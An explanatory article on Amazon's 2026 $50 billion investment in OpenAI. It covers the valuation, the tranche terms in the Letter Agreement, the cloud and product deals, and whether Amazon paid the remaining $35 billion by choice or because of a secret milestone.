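# Amazon's early payment of the remaining $35 billion of its OpenAI investment

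## The February 2026 deal between Amazon and OpenAI

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with the first $15 billion due within five weeks. Amazon could pay the other $35 billion at any time, but had to pay it only if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or reached a milestone that the two companies have kept secret. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which drew on Amazon's filing of 31 July. OpenAI was still a private company, and nobody had announced that it had reached the milestone. Why did Amazon pay the $35 billion so soon, and how does the money affect OpenAI's spending on computing power?

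Much of Amazon's profit comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, which rents out computers and software in Amazon's data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS brought in about a fifth of the company's sales and $14.2 billion of its $23.9 billion operating income (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI is an attractive customer for AWS because it needs enormous numbers of chips to train large AI models and sell access to them, and it largely rents those chips from cloud companies. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026), the announcement of the funding round, reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million paying consumers.

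The two companies had been talking since long before the deal. GeekWire found that the investment contract refers to a nondisclosure agreement of 23 May 2023, almost three years earlier. For much of that period, OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft, its largest existing investor, were an obstacle to a deal. Amazon meanwhile invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and a direct rival of OpenAI, and it now backs both companies. Its investment in Anthropic had reached $8 billion by November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal*.

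### The funding round and the $852 billion valuation

Amazon bought its shares in a funding round, in which a company sells new shares to several investors at an agreed price. A month before the deal, Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) reported that Amazon might supply as much as half of a round of up to $100 billion. On 27 February, OpenAI announced a round of $110 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion. Nvidia, whose chips run most of OpenAI's models, and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, committed $30 billion each.

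OpenAI gave the price of the round as a $730 billion *pre-money valuation*. This is the value that a company and its new investors agree on for the business as it stands, before their cash arrives. Add the cash and the result is the *post-money valuation*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* did the sum for the February announcement and got $840 billion. More investors then joined, and when the round closed on 31 March OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion of committed capital and a post-money valuation of $852 billion:

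- 27 February: $730 billion + $110 billion = $840 billion
- 31 March: $730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

OpenAI's pre-money valuation stayed at $730 billion over the month between the $730 billion and $852 billion headlines. The higher figure is post-money, so it includes the cash raised in the round, to which later investors added $12 billion. They included Microsoft, many venture capital firms and asset managers, and individuals who invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

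An investor's stake is its investment divided by the post-money valuation. Amazon's $50 billion divided by $852 billion gives 5.9 per cent. Dividing by the pre-money figure would give 6.8 per cent, which is too high because it leaves out the new shares. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account of the Financial Times's reporting, put the stake somewhat lower, at about 5 per cent. Any shares OpenAI has issued since the round would lower Amazon's percentage, but Amazon declined to comment on the size of its holding, so the difference remains unexplained.

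Some of the "committed capital" was also conditional. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) noted that $35 billion of Amazon's share, or 29 per cent of the whole round, was contingent on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. Without it, the same arithmetic gives a post-money valuation of $817 billion. The $852 billion valuation, the best-known number about OpenAI in the spring of 2026, therefore included a payment that Amazon did not yet owe and might not have owed for years.

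The $852 billion figure is now out of date. On 6 November 2026, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a new round at $1.25 trillion. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, put the amount raised at $15 billion. Amazon's contract fixed its second payment at the same price per share as the rest of the earlier round, whenever Amazon chose to pay.

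### Preferred stock in two tranches

Amazon bought Series C Preferred Stock, a class of shares OpenAI created for this round. Preferred stock typically ranks ahead of common stock, a company's ordinary shares. If the company fails, or is sold for less than investors paid, holders of preferred stock are paid before holders of common stock get anything. If OpenAI goes public, the preferred stock converts into common stock, and Amazon expects a customary lock-up, a period after the listing in which it may not sell. The conversion and lock-up details come from Amazon's July quarterly report, as summarized in Chinese in 金融界's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI 500亿美元全额投资 分阶段投入C轮优先股* (2026).

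Amazon's investment had two *tranches*, or separate payments. The first was the $15 billion due on 31 March 2026, and the second was the $35 billion. Investors like paying in tranches because they can hold money back until the company has delivered something.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that a listed US company files after signing a major contract, describes the $35 billion as "separate from and in addition to" the first purchase. A separate equity commitment letter, the Letter Agreement, governs it. An Amazon subsidiary signed the letter as buyer, and Amazon itself guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations. In a joint press release the same day, Amazon and OpenAI wrote that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That wording did not indicate that Amazon could pay whenever it liked.

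### The cloud contract and the Trainium chips

Amazon and OpenAI also signed two commercial agreements on 27 February, one for cloud services and one for joint products. Neither company has published the agreements, so outsiders know about them only from the press release and a few lines in Amazon's filings.

The cloud agreement expanded a November 2025 contract in which OpenAI had promised to spend at least $38 billion with AWS over seven years. In return, OpenAI got access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia graphics processors, the chips most large AI models run on. The February agreement added $100 billion over eight years, bringing the total to $138 billion. Spread evenly, the addition alone would cost OpenAI $12.5 billion a year. OpenAI said its total revenue at the end of March was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year.

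The new money is largely for a different chip, Amazon's own Trainium, which customers rent through AWS and which Amazon designed as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's processors. As part of the expansion, OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The commitment covers the current generation, Trainium3, and the next, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. GeekWire pointed out that OpenAI was the second major AI laboratory to sign up for Trainium, after Anthropic, which was already training models on it.

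A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power. Companies describe data centres by the power they draw because it gives a fair idea of their size, while a count of chips is of little use when chips change so much from one generation to the next. A large nuclear power plant produces about 1 gigawatt, so the Trainium chips OpenAI promised to rent would use the output of about two such plants.

This large amount of computing does not make Amazon OpenAI's main supplier. In the same funding announcement, OpenAI said it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 2 for training new models and 3 for inference (running finished models to answer users). A month later, OpenAI still called Nvidia the foundation of its infrastructure and named Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google alongside AWS as its cloud providers. Amazon has also promised more Trainium capacity to Anthropic (up to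 5 gigawatts) than to OpenAI.

In its April results, Amazon said that OpenAI's use of the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity "begins ramping in 2027". Amazon paid the last of the $35 billion in July, months before that ramp was due to begin, so the early payment was not for capacity that OpenAI had already begun to use on that scale.

### Frontier, the Stateful Runtime Environment and custom models

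The second commercial contract, the Joint Collaboration Agreement, concerns products. Most of them involve AI *agents*, which are systems that work through a task in many steps and use other software as they go.

Frontier is OpenAI's platform for companies that want to run many agents at once. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 5 February, three weeks before the Amazon deal, with HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first customers. It connects agents to a company's scattered data, gives them a place to run code and handle files, and lets managers check the quality of the agents' work. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, which limit the systems it can use, much like an employee's login.

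Under the February deal, AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier. Businesses can still buy Frontier directly from OpenAI, but AWS is the only outside cloud company that can sell it. GeekWire reported that Frontier would continue to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The two companies agreed to jointly build a product called the Stateful Runtime Environment. Software developers usually reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A *stateless* API keeps no memory of earlier requests. This is fine for translating a paragraph but awkward for a task with many steps. An agent that processes invoices, for example, may have to read a document, look up the supplier, wait two days for a manager's approval and then pick up where it left off. With a stateless API, the customer's own developers must write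 the software that stores the half-finished work, recovers from errors and tracks who approved what.

A *stateful* environment keeps an agent's working context from step to step. As OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explained, this context includes the agent's history, the state of its tools and the limits of its permissions. The environment runs inside the customer's own AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers AI models from many developers. The distinction between stateless and stateful also mattered legally, because Microsoft held exclusive rights over OpenAI's stateless APIs.

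The companies expected to launch the environment within a few months. On 28 April OpenAI (2026) announced it in limited preview under a new name, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, and in November the product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, still labelled it a preview. Ordinary access to OpenAI's models, which the February press release had not listed as a separate part of the deal, came sooner. It also began as a limited preview in April, but according to Amazon (2026), GPT-5.5 and the coding agent Codex followed on Bedrock in June, the GPT-5.6 models in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. By the time Amazon finished paying, AWS customers could buy OpenAI's leading models, but the jointly built product was still in preview.

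Under the last item, OpenAI agreed to help develop customised versions of its models for Amazon's own use. Amazon's teams can adapt these for customer-facing applications and agents, alongside Nova, Amazon's in-house family of models. The companies did not name the applications. Neither the filing nor the press release mentions Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in this connection, though it is an obvious candidate.

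On the available evidence, none of these products is worth close to $50 billion, and the companies put no price on them. But the products directly affected the investment, because Amazon's commitment to invest the remaining $35 billion would have ended if the Joint Collaboration Agreement had ended before Amazon paid.

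## What the contract required Amazon to pay, and when

The terms for the $35 billion are in the Letter Agreement of 27 February 2026. Amazon blacked out several of the most important passages in the 15-page public copy, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), but the main structure is still visible. Amazon could have kept its $35 billion if OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor reached the secret milestone by the end of 2028.

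### The price of each share

Amazon promised to buy 50,895,254 Commitment Shares for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 a share. GeekWire noticed that the total is $552.02 short of $35 billion. The letter did not allow fractional shares, and $552.02 was too little to buy another whole share.

Shares in the first tranche cost the same. To four decimal places the price was $687.6869, so the two purchases come to:

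- First tranche, due 31 March 2026: 21,812,252 shares × $687.6869 = $15.0 billion
- Commitment Shares: 50,895,254 shares × $687.6869 = $35.0 billion

That makes 72,707,506 shares in all. At the same price, OpenAI's $730 billion pre-money valuation implies that it counted about 1.06 billion shares before the round.

The price per share would have been the same in December 2028 as in March 2026, unless a mechanical change such as a stock split altered it. If OpenAI had split each share into ten, Amazon's commitment would have become 508,952,540 shares at about $68.77, for the same total.

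Amazon also had some protection if OpenAI's value fell. Each share of Series C Preferred Stock has a *conversion price*, which determines how many shares of common stock it turns into. When a company later sells new shares cheaply, holders of preferred stock are often compensated with a lower conversion price, which gives them more common stock. An investor would normally expect this only for shares it already owns, but the letter extended it to the shares Amazon had not yet bought, as if Amazon had held them all along.

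If OpenAI had sold new shares cheaply enough to cut the conversion price by 20 per cent, from $687.69 to $550.15, each preferred share would have converted into 1.25 shares of common stock. Amazon would still have paid $687.69 for each remaining preferred share, but its cost per share of common stock would have been $550.15. The 20 per cent is only an illustration. The real formula is in OpenAI's certificate of designation, which sets out the rights of the Series C shares. Protection of this kind normally applies only when the new shares are cheaper, so a sale at a higher price would leave the conversion price unchanged.

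With a fixed price and this protection, Amazon had little obvious reason to hurry, which is why its early payment needs explaining.

### Buying by choice

At any time before a listing, Amazon could buy all or any part of the remaining shares "in its sole discretion". It only had to give OpenAI written notice, which could be an email. The *closing*, when the money and the shares change hands, would take place on the sixth business day after the notice. If Amazon had sent an email on the morning of Monday 1 June 2026, the closing would have fallen on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon could do this as often as it wanted until it had bought all the shares.

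OpenAI had little power to delay or refuse the payment. It could postpone a closing by up to 20 more business days for "reasonable regulatory reasons", so the longest possible wait from notice to payment was a little over five weeks. Nothing in the visible text let OpenAI turn down the money because it no longer liked the price. Amazon also had to meet some conditions, but most of these are in the share purchase agreement signed by all the investors in the round, which Amazon did not attach to its filing.

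OpenAI lost even the right to postpone once it had agreed to a takeover or told Amazon of a planned listing. In a takeover, Amazon's purchase had to close at least two business days before the takeover did, and OpenAI had to warn Amazon at least seven business days ahead. If a buyer had offered $1,000 a share for OpenAI, Amazon could have bought its remaining shares at $687.69 and sold them at a profit of more than $300 each. It could have declined to buy if the offer had been $400, because OpenAI could not force it to buy while a takeover agreement was in place.

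### The Mandatory Funding Event

If a Mandatory Funding Event occurred, Amazon had to buy every remaining share. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon had to buy the shares five business days after receiving the notice, so the payment should have come within seven business days of the event. A late notice would have delayed the payment by the same number of days, but Amazon would still have had to pay.

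Amazon had to confirm in the letter that it would have the money available at each closing, because seven business days is a short time to find as much as $35 billion.

The public does not know what the event was because Amazon blacked out its definition. Amazon also blacked out some words directly after the duty to buy. Those words may contain an exception or a limit, so the rule as GeekWire and others have described it could be incomplete. The number of targets is also uncertain, because the letter defines a single event but the summary in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) refers to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". The event may have combined several targets, or OpenAI may have had a choice of ways to reach it.

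*Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), a post by the financial data company Calcbench, quotes almost the same summary from Amazon's quarterly report of 30 April, two months after Amazon signed the contract.

The visible text of the contract makes OpenAI responsible for announcing that it has reached the milestone. It includes no procedure for checking the announcement, though the hidden definition may contain one. If the two companies had disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached the milestone, the dispute would have gone to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, without a jury.

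### A planned stock market listing

The other event that would have required Amazon to pay was a listing of OpenAI's shares in the United States. This could be an initial public offering, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, or a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading. A listing only in London or Hong Kong would not have counted.

A company preparing to list files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It can file confidentially at first and publish the document later. Under the letter, OpenAI had to notify Amazon after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before the listing was likely to happen. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares on the later of two dates:

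- four weeks after OpenAI's notice
- five business days after OpenAI filed its S-1 publicly

Under this timetable, Amazon would normally have paid before the listing. If OpenAI had given the minimum six weeks' notice and published its S-1 early enough, Amazon's payment would have been due two weeks before the listing. Amazon's 8-K summary is less precise about the timing, since it ties the obligation to OpenAI "consummating" a listing.

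The difference matters because companies sometimes cancel a listing at the last moment when markets fall. The payment would have come due once Amazon had received the notice and OpenAI had published its S-1, and nothing in the visible text required OpenAI to return the money if it then cancelled. Amazon would have held $35 billion more of preferred stock in a company that was still private. If the listing had gone ahead, new public investors would have been buying into a company that already had Amazon's cash.

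In some cases the purchase could have been delayed until after the listing, for example because a regulator had not finished its review. Amazon would then have received common stock instead of preferred stock. The letter set the number of shares by dividing the unpaid amount by $687.69 and applying the conversion ratio, so Amazon would have paid the same effective price regardless of the market price.

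### The closing conditions

Even when an event had made payment compulsory, Amazon had to complete the purchase only if certain closing conditions held on the day:

- OpenAI's formal statements about itself in the share purchase agreement were still accurate, apart from minor errors, and it had kept its promises to Amazon. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify this.
- The necessary regulators had approved the purchase, and no law or court order prohibited it.
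- OpenAI had not signed an agreement to sell itself.
- OpenAI was not in bankruptcy or any similar process.
- A condition about the Specified Event held. Amazon blacked out the wording.
- Two conditions about the companies' commercial agreements held. Amazon blacked out these as well.

The letter also brought in two conditions from the share purchase agreement by number, without repeating them.

All of these conditions protected Amazon, and Amazon could waive them. They limited OpenAI's power to demand the money far more than Amazon's freedom to pay it. For example, Amazon could go ahead with the purchase even if OpenAI had broken a promise. In practice, the exception was a legal prohibition, because a waiver between two companies does not make an illegal purchase legal.

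Two of the conditions could postpone a purchase. If a regulator's approval was missing on the due date, or the Specified Event condition was not met, the closing moved to five business days after the condition was met or Amazon waived it. All the other conditions then had to hold on the new date, which made a delay risky for OpenAI. If it had agreed to a takeover while waiting for a regulator, for example, Amazon could have refused to buy.

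The letter also covered the possibility that Amazon could legally buy only some of the shares, for example because merger law can require a government review before an investor's holding passes a certain size. Amazon then had to buy as many shares as the law allowed, and the rest remained part of its unpaid commitment. Either company could insist on completing the purchase later, once it was legal and the other conditions were met.

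The letter contains a few clues about what the Specified Event was. It could start and later stop, because there is a matching definition of a "Specified Event Termination", and more than one could happen. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days after its senior managers became aware of one, so it was probably something that could happen to OpenAI without OpenAI choosing it. The rule on partly legal purchases mentions the end of such events alongside regulatory approval, which suggests a legal obstacle. A lawsuit or a government investigation would fit these clues, but other things might too.

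### If Amazon had refused to pay

If Amazon had refused to pay once payment was due and the conditions held, OpenAI could have asked the court for *specific performance*, an order to carry out the contract. Both companies had given up the right to argue that such an order would be inappropriate. For a company that needs cash to pay its suppliers, this is usually better than suing for damages, because it would first have to prove how much it had lost to get damages.

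Except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, neither company could recover more in damages under the letter than the part of the $35 billion still unpaid. If Amazon had bought $10 billion of the shares and then defaulted, the limit would have been $25 billion. OpenAI also gave up any claim against Amazon for lost profits. Claims under the cloud and product agreements were separate and did not count towards the limit.

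The buyer named in the letter was a Nevada subsidiary that Amazon uses to hold investments. Such a company can pay only what its assets cover, so Amazon's guarantee of its obligations made the commitment more secure. Under the guarantee, OpenAI could claim the money from Amazon without suing the subsidiary first.

### How the commitment could end

The commitment ended automatically at the earliest of these:

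- Amazon had paid for all the Commitment Shares and received them.
- The Joint Collaboration Agreement had validly terminated.
- Twelve months had passed since a listing, a Specified Event had occurred before that listing, and the event was still unresolved.
- It was 31 December 2028.

Termination would have cancelled OpenAI's duty to sell as well as Amazon's duty to buy, though press coverage treated the commitment mainly as money that Amazon might owe. If OpenAI's shares had doubled in value and the Joint Collaboration Agreement had then ended, Amazon would have lost the right to buy 50.9 million shares at half their market value. The termination clause was a risk to Amazon whenever the shares were worth more than $687.69, and to OpenAI whenever it needed the cash.

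The Joint Collaboration Agreement is unpublished, so it is not known how either company could have terminated it. The word "valid" in the clause implies that a company could not avoid the $35 billion investment just by declaring that agreement over. The letter also preserved liability for any wilful and material breach before termination, so Amazon could not have ignored a payment due in November 2028 and relied on the December deadline to cancel it.

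The rule about an unresolved Specified Event applied only if OpenAI had gone public while the event was continuing. OpenAI would then have had a year to resolve it, or until 31 December 2028 if that came first.

If OpenAI had stayed private and missed the milestone, it could not have demanded any of the $35 billion in the 34 months between the signing and the deadline.

### What Amazon blacked out

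Apart from email addresses, Amazon removed nine passages from the public copy.

| Blacked-out passages | What the visible text shows |
|---|---|
| Definition of "Mandatory Funding Event" | The event obliged Amazon to buy every remaining share |
| Words after the duty to buy on a Mandatory Funding Event | Nothing, though an exception or limit could go here |
| Definitions of "Specified Event" and "Specified Event Termination", and the related closing condition | The event could begin and end, and could delay payment |
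| Two closing conditions headed "Commercial Agreements" | Amazon could waive both |
| Definition of "Material Breach" | No visible clause uses the term |
| Definition of "Specified Regulatory Approval" | Amazon needed these approvals to buy lawfully |

The definition of "Material Breach" is hidden, and the term is not used anywhere else in the public text. Lawyers define a term because they intend to use it, so it must appear in another hidden passage, most likely the two conditions about commercial agreements. If so, Amazon may have had the right to withhold the $35 billion when OpenAI seriously broke its cloud or product contract, even if that contract was still in force.

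Amazon marked the omissions as information that "is not material" and that it treats as confidential. This wording is standard in US filings, but it is odd to apply it to the definition of an event that could make Amazon pay $35 billion in about a week.

### Was the secret milestone artificial general intelligence?

On 25 February, two days before the companies signed, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the $35 billion "could hinge" on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities. The site cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and said the terms were still under negotiation.

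Reuters soon summarised the claim in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (Sharma, 2026), but could not immediately verify it. PYMNTS repeated it when Amazon finished paying. Neither article adds evidence, because both rely on the same three people.

Calcbench credits the Financial Times with the claim that OpenAI had to achieve AGI. But 张, summarising the newspaper's report of 1 August, describes the milestone more loosely as a major breakthrough in AI technology. The two descriptions are compatible, but a breakthrough could be much less than AGI. The newspaper may have had its own sources, but neither summary explains how it knew.

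The best reason to believe The Information is that the rest of its story was right. Before the announcement, it reported the $15 billion up front, the $35 billion to follow, the listing trigger and the $730 billion valuation. People who knew those details probably also knew the other trigger, at least as it stood in the draft. OpenAI had also put AGI into a major contract before. According to The Decoder, another technology news site, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still contained a definition of AGI and an accompanying process in February 2026.

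However, GeekWire took a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. It quoted Altman as saying, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," in a joint interview with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, on CNBC (2026) on the day of the announcement.

Altman's remark ruled out deals that stop at AGI, so it does not address The Information's claim that AGI would trigger a payment. Full payment would have ended the Letter Agreement, so an AGI trigger would technically have made one contract stop. But people would not normally call this a deal that stops, because Amazon would have owned the shares, OpenAI would have had the money, and the cloud and product agreements would have continued.

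Altman's wording makes more sense as a contrast with the Microsoft contract, which could have ended early if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI gave up that arrangement two months later. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, reported that the Microsoft agreement would now run through 2032 whatever happened. Altman may also have meant that OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of all its new contracts. If so, the remark counts against the claim, but only weakly, because he did not say that.

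The timetable in the letter is a better reason for doubt. Amazon had to pay within days of the milestone, which is much easier to arrange when everyone can agree on the date it was reached, and there is no agreed test for AGI. The lawyers could have defined AGI by something measurable, such as a score on a set of tasks, but the milestone might then have had little to do with what most people mean by the term. The companies' February announcement that the money would follow "in the coming months" also fits a planned listing better than a bet on human-level AI, though it may not have referred to both triggers.

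The best-supported guess is still that the milestone was AGI under some contractual definition, though this rests mainly on one report about an unfinished draft. What the milestone was also mattered less after the summer because, by 张's account of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had neither reached it nor gone public when Amazon made its last payment.

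## What Amazon paid, and whether it had a choice

Amazon paid OpenAI the $50 billion in at least three instalments over four months. It disclosed the full sequence on 31 July 2026 in its quarterly report to the SEC (Form 10-Q). TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of the filing, and PYMNTS both report payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June.

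OpenAI had received all of the remaining $35 billion by 31 July, and by then it had held $13.7 billion of it for at least a month. Some press coverage at the start of August combined the last two amounts, which gave the impression of a single $35 billion payment that month. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, described the news as an early transfer of the remaining $35 billion.

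At $687.69 a share, the payments bought roughly these numbers of shares:

| Period | Amount | Shares bought | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion |
| Second quarter | $13.7 billion | 19.9 million | $28.7 billion |
| After 30 June | $21.3 billion | 31.0 million | $50.0 billion |

### When the money arrived

The $15 billion payment has the clearest date. Amazon had to make it on 31 March, the last day of the first quarter, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter confirms that it paid on time. The cash flow statement shows $15.4 billion spent on acquisitions and stakes in unlisted companies, so OpenAI accounts for nearly all of it.

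The best clue about the $13.7 billion is that Amazon mentioned no further purchase of OpenAI shares in the same report, released on 30 April, and described the whole $35 billion as stock it still had the option to buy. Companies use these reports to tell shareholders about large transactions since the end of the quarter, and Amazon reported that it had bought another $5 billion of Anthropic stock, agreed to make up to $20 billion more available to Anthropic, and signed a deal to acquire Globalstar, a satellite operator, for about $10.9 billion.

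A $13.7 billion purchase would have been larger than the Globalstar acquisition, so Amazon would probably have mentioned it. The payment therefore most likely came in May or June. But Amazon may have finished drafting the report some days before publishing it (its share count for Amazon is as of 22 April), so it could have left out a purchase made in the last week of April.

According to 张, the Financial Times reported on 1 August that OpenAI had received the last of the money that week. Amazon's filing of Friday 31 July already described the investment as complete, so the final payment must have arrived between Monday 27 July and that Friday. If Amazon was buying by choice and OpenAI did not postpone the closing, then under the contract's six-business-day rule Amazon must have given its last notice between 17 and 23 July.

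The phrase "last batch" also doesn't show whether Amazon paid the $21.3 billion all at once. Amazon could split its investment into any number of purchases, and the published summaries give only totals for each period. The $13.7 billion may also have been more than one payment.

### Is Amazon's stake 5 or 5.9 per cent?

Amazon's 72,707,506 shares are 5.9 per cent of the roughly 1.239 billion shares that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation implies. 张's article and Sina's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026) both give a figure of about 5 per cent, but both were summarising the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

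Ordinary rounding does not explain the gap, since 5.9 rounds to 6. The 5 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the valuation of about $852 billion that 张 gives in the same article. Five per cent of that is $42.6 billion, so Amazon would have paid $50 billion for shares worth $7.4 billion less, even though the valuation is based on the price it paid.

OpenAI is unlikely to have issued enough new shares to bring Amazon's stake down to 5 per cent. It would have needed to issue about 215 million, an increase of 17 per cent in a few months. At the price Amazon paid, selling that many would have raised about $148 billion, more than the whole $122 billion round, and a sale that large would almost certainly have been noticed.

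Employee stock options could also explain the difference. Some calculations of a stake include unissued shares that employees or investors have a right to acquire. However, Verdict, a business news site, called the February valuation of $840 billion "fully diluted", which normally means the share count already includes these. The cause of the difference is not documented, and the 5 per cent figure may simply be 5.9 rounded down. For August 2026, 5.9 per cent is the better figure because it follows from published numbers.

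A stake of this size gives Amazon little control. In its first-quarter report, Amazon did not use the equity method for OpenAI, which applies when an investor has significant influence over a company. Amazon's OpenAI shares probably still carry votes. Amazon describes its Anthropic stock as nonvoting but does not describe its OpenAI stock that way, and the Letter Agreement mentions a separate class called "Series C-NV", presumably the nonvoting version.

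### When Amazon can sell

Amazon's preferred stock would convert into common stock in a public offering or, according to TMTPost, in another "liquidity event", meaning a transaction that lets investors turn their shares into money. On conversion, Amazon loses its priority over common shareholders. Securities law will continue to restrict Amazon's sales even after the expected lock-up ends.

Lock-ups commonly last about six months. In August, Sina reported that OpenAI was likely to begin the listing process in 2027. On that timetable, Amazon could not sell its shares on the stock market until well into 2027, and perhaps not until 2028. Amazon would probably have faced a lock-up even if it had waited for the listing to pay, but it could have kept the $35 billion in the meantime.

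Paying the remaining $35 billion left Amazon's maximum loss on OpenAI, by its own measure, at about $50 billion, before any change in the value of the shares. Amazon calculates its maximum loss on such investments by adding their value in its accounts to any money it has promised but not yet paid. On 31 March, that meant $15 billion in shares and $35 billion in promises. Before the payment, however, the promise might have lapsed, and Amazon has no right to take the money back now that it has paid.

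### In what sense the payment was early

The payment had no due date, although Darth Sahara describes it as *досрочно*, which means ahead of one. Amazon finished paying 29 months before 31 December 2028, the day its commitment would have expired. Unlike a borrower who repays a loan early, Amazon might never have owed the money.

Amazon paid early relative to a listing, which was at least five months away even on the most optimistic reading of the 2027 forecast. But the timing was consistent with the companies' February press release, which promised the $35 billion "in the coming months". Amazon completed the payment five months after that release.

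The release added that the money would follow "when certain conditions are met". Press reports generally took this to mean the listing or the secret milestone, which makes the July payment hard to explain. But the Letter Agreement uses "conditions" to mean the closing conditions, such as regulatory approval and the hidden terms about the companies' commercial agreements. The companies may have meant that Amazon already planned to buy the shares within months, once these were met. If so, Amazon paid roughly on schedule, and neither the listing nor the milestone had to happen first. The release is too vague to show which reading is right.

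### The case that Amazon chose to pay

The contract allowed for payment in three ways, and outsiders can rule out the one triggered by OpenAI's listing. Amazon would have had to pay on that basis only after OpenAI published its registration statement, which outsiders would have seen. Amazon therefore either chose to pay or had to pay because OpenAI reached a milestone without announcing it.

The most direct evidence is the Financial Times report that neither trigger had occurred. According to 张, people familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to put in the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. That account describes a choice, because Amazon would not have needed to agree if the milestone had already made payment compulsory. The newspaper may have relied only on the lack of an announcement to conclude that OpenAI had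 missed the milestone. Still, sources who knew what Amazon was waiting for would probably have known whether it had to pay.

*Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, assumed that Amazon paid because milestones had been met, noting that its filing "doesn't say which milestones released the money". But the contract allowed Amazon to buy the shares even if no milestone had been met.

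Amazon gave no reason for the payment, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS cites. Its silence does not favour either explanation, because Amazon would have had little reason to announce that OpenAI had reached the milestone if it had agreed to keep it secret, and no duty to explain the payment if it simply wanted the shares.

### What the size of the payments suggests

The contract is better evidence of whether Amazon had a choice. Once OpenAI gave notice of a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon had five business days to buy "all of the Remaining Commitment Shares". Amazon bought 39 per cent of them, for $13.7 billion, by 30 June and did not finish buying the rest until 27 July at the earliest. If the milestone had forced the first payment, the other $21.3 billion should have come with it, whereas a buyer acting by choice could split the purchase however it liked.

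This argument could be wrong for a few reasons. The words Amazon blacked out directly after the duty to buy all the shares might have allowed payment in instalments. The two companies could also have agreed on a different closing date or amended the contract. But for the milestone explanation to be true in any of these cases, OpenAI would have had to reach a secret milestone and then accept its money in instalments, and the newspaper reporting on the payment would have had to miss both facts.

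Under the letter, if the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first, Amazon had to buy those and leave the rest for later. This is another possibility, as it would produce a part payment followed by the remainder, much as happened.

Antitrust law is an obvious possible source of such a limit. In the United States, a company planning certain large share purchases must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. Amazon signed the deal on 27 February and was due to pay the first $15 billion on 31 March, 32 days later. That would have left just enough time for a review, but the date may have been chosen simply because it was the end of the quarter.

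The public record does not show whether a review took place. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists cases in which regulators ended the waiting period early, and the list for February has no entry for Amazon and OpenAI. That is expected, because the latest entries date from 24 February, three days before the companies signed, and the list does not include purchases that go through the full waiting period.

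Even if there was a review, US antitrust rules are a poor explanation for a pause at $28.7 billion. Once a large purchase of voting shares has cleared, the buyer can generally keep buying for five years without a new notification until it reaches the next threshold, which for an investment of this size is 25 per cent of the company. Amazon had less than 4 per cent after its second-quarter purchase. If its shares carry no votes, the notification rule does not cover their purchase at all. No evidence points to a legal cause, but one remains possible, because a foreign regulator could have imposed some other limit and Amazon blacked out the definition of the approvals it needed.

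### The last $21.3 billion

The part payment shows that Amazon probably made the $13.7 billion purchase by choice. The same argument doesn't apply to the $21.3 billion, because that was the entire remainder, exactly what Amazon would have owed if OpenAI had reached the milestone in July.

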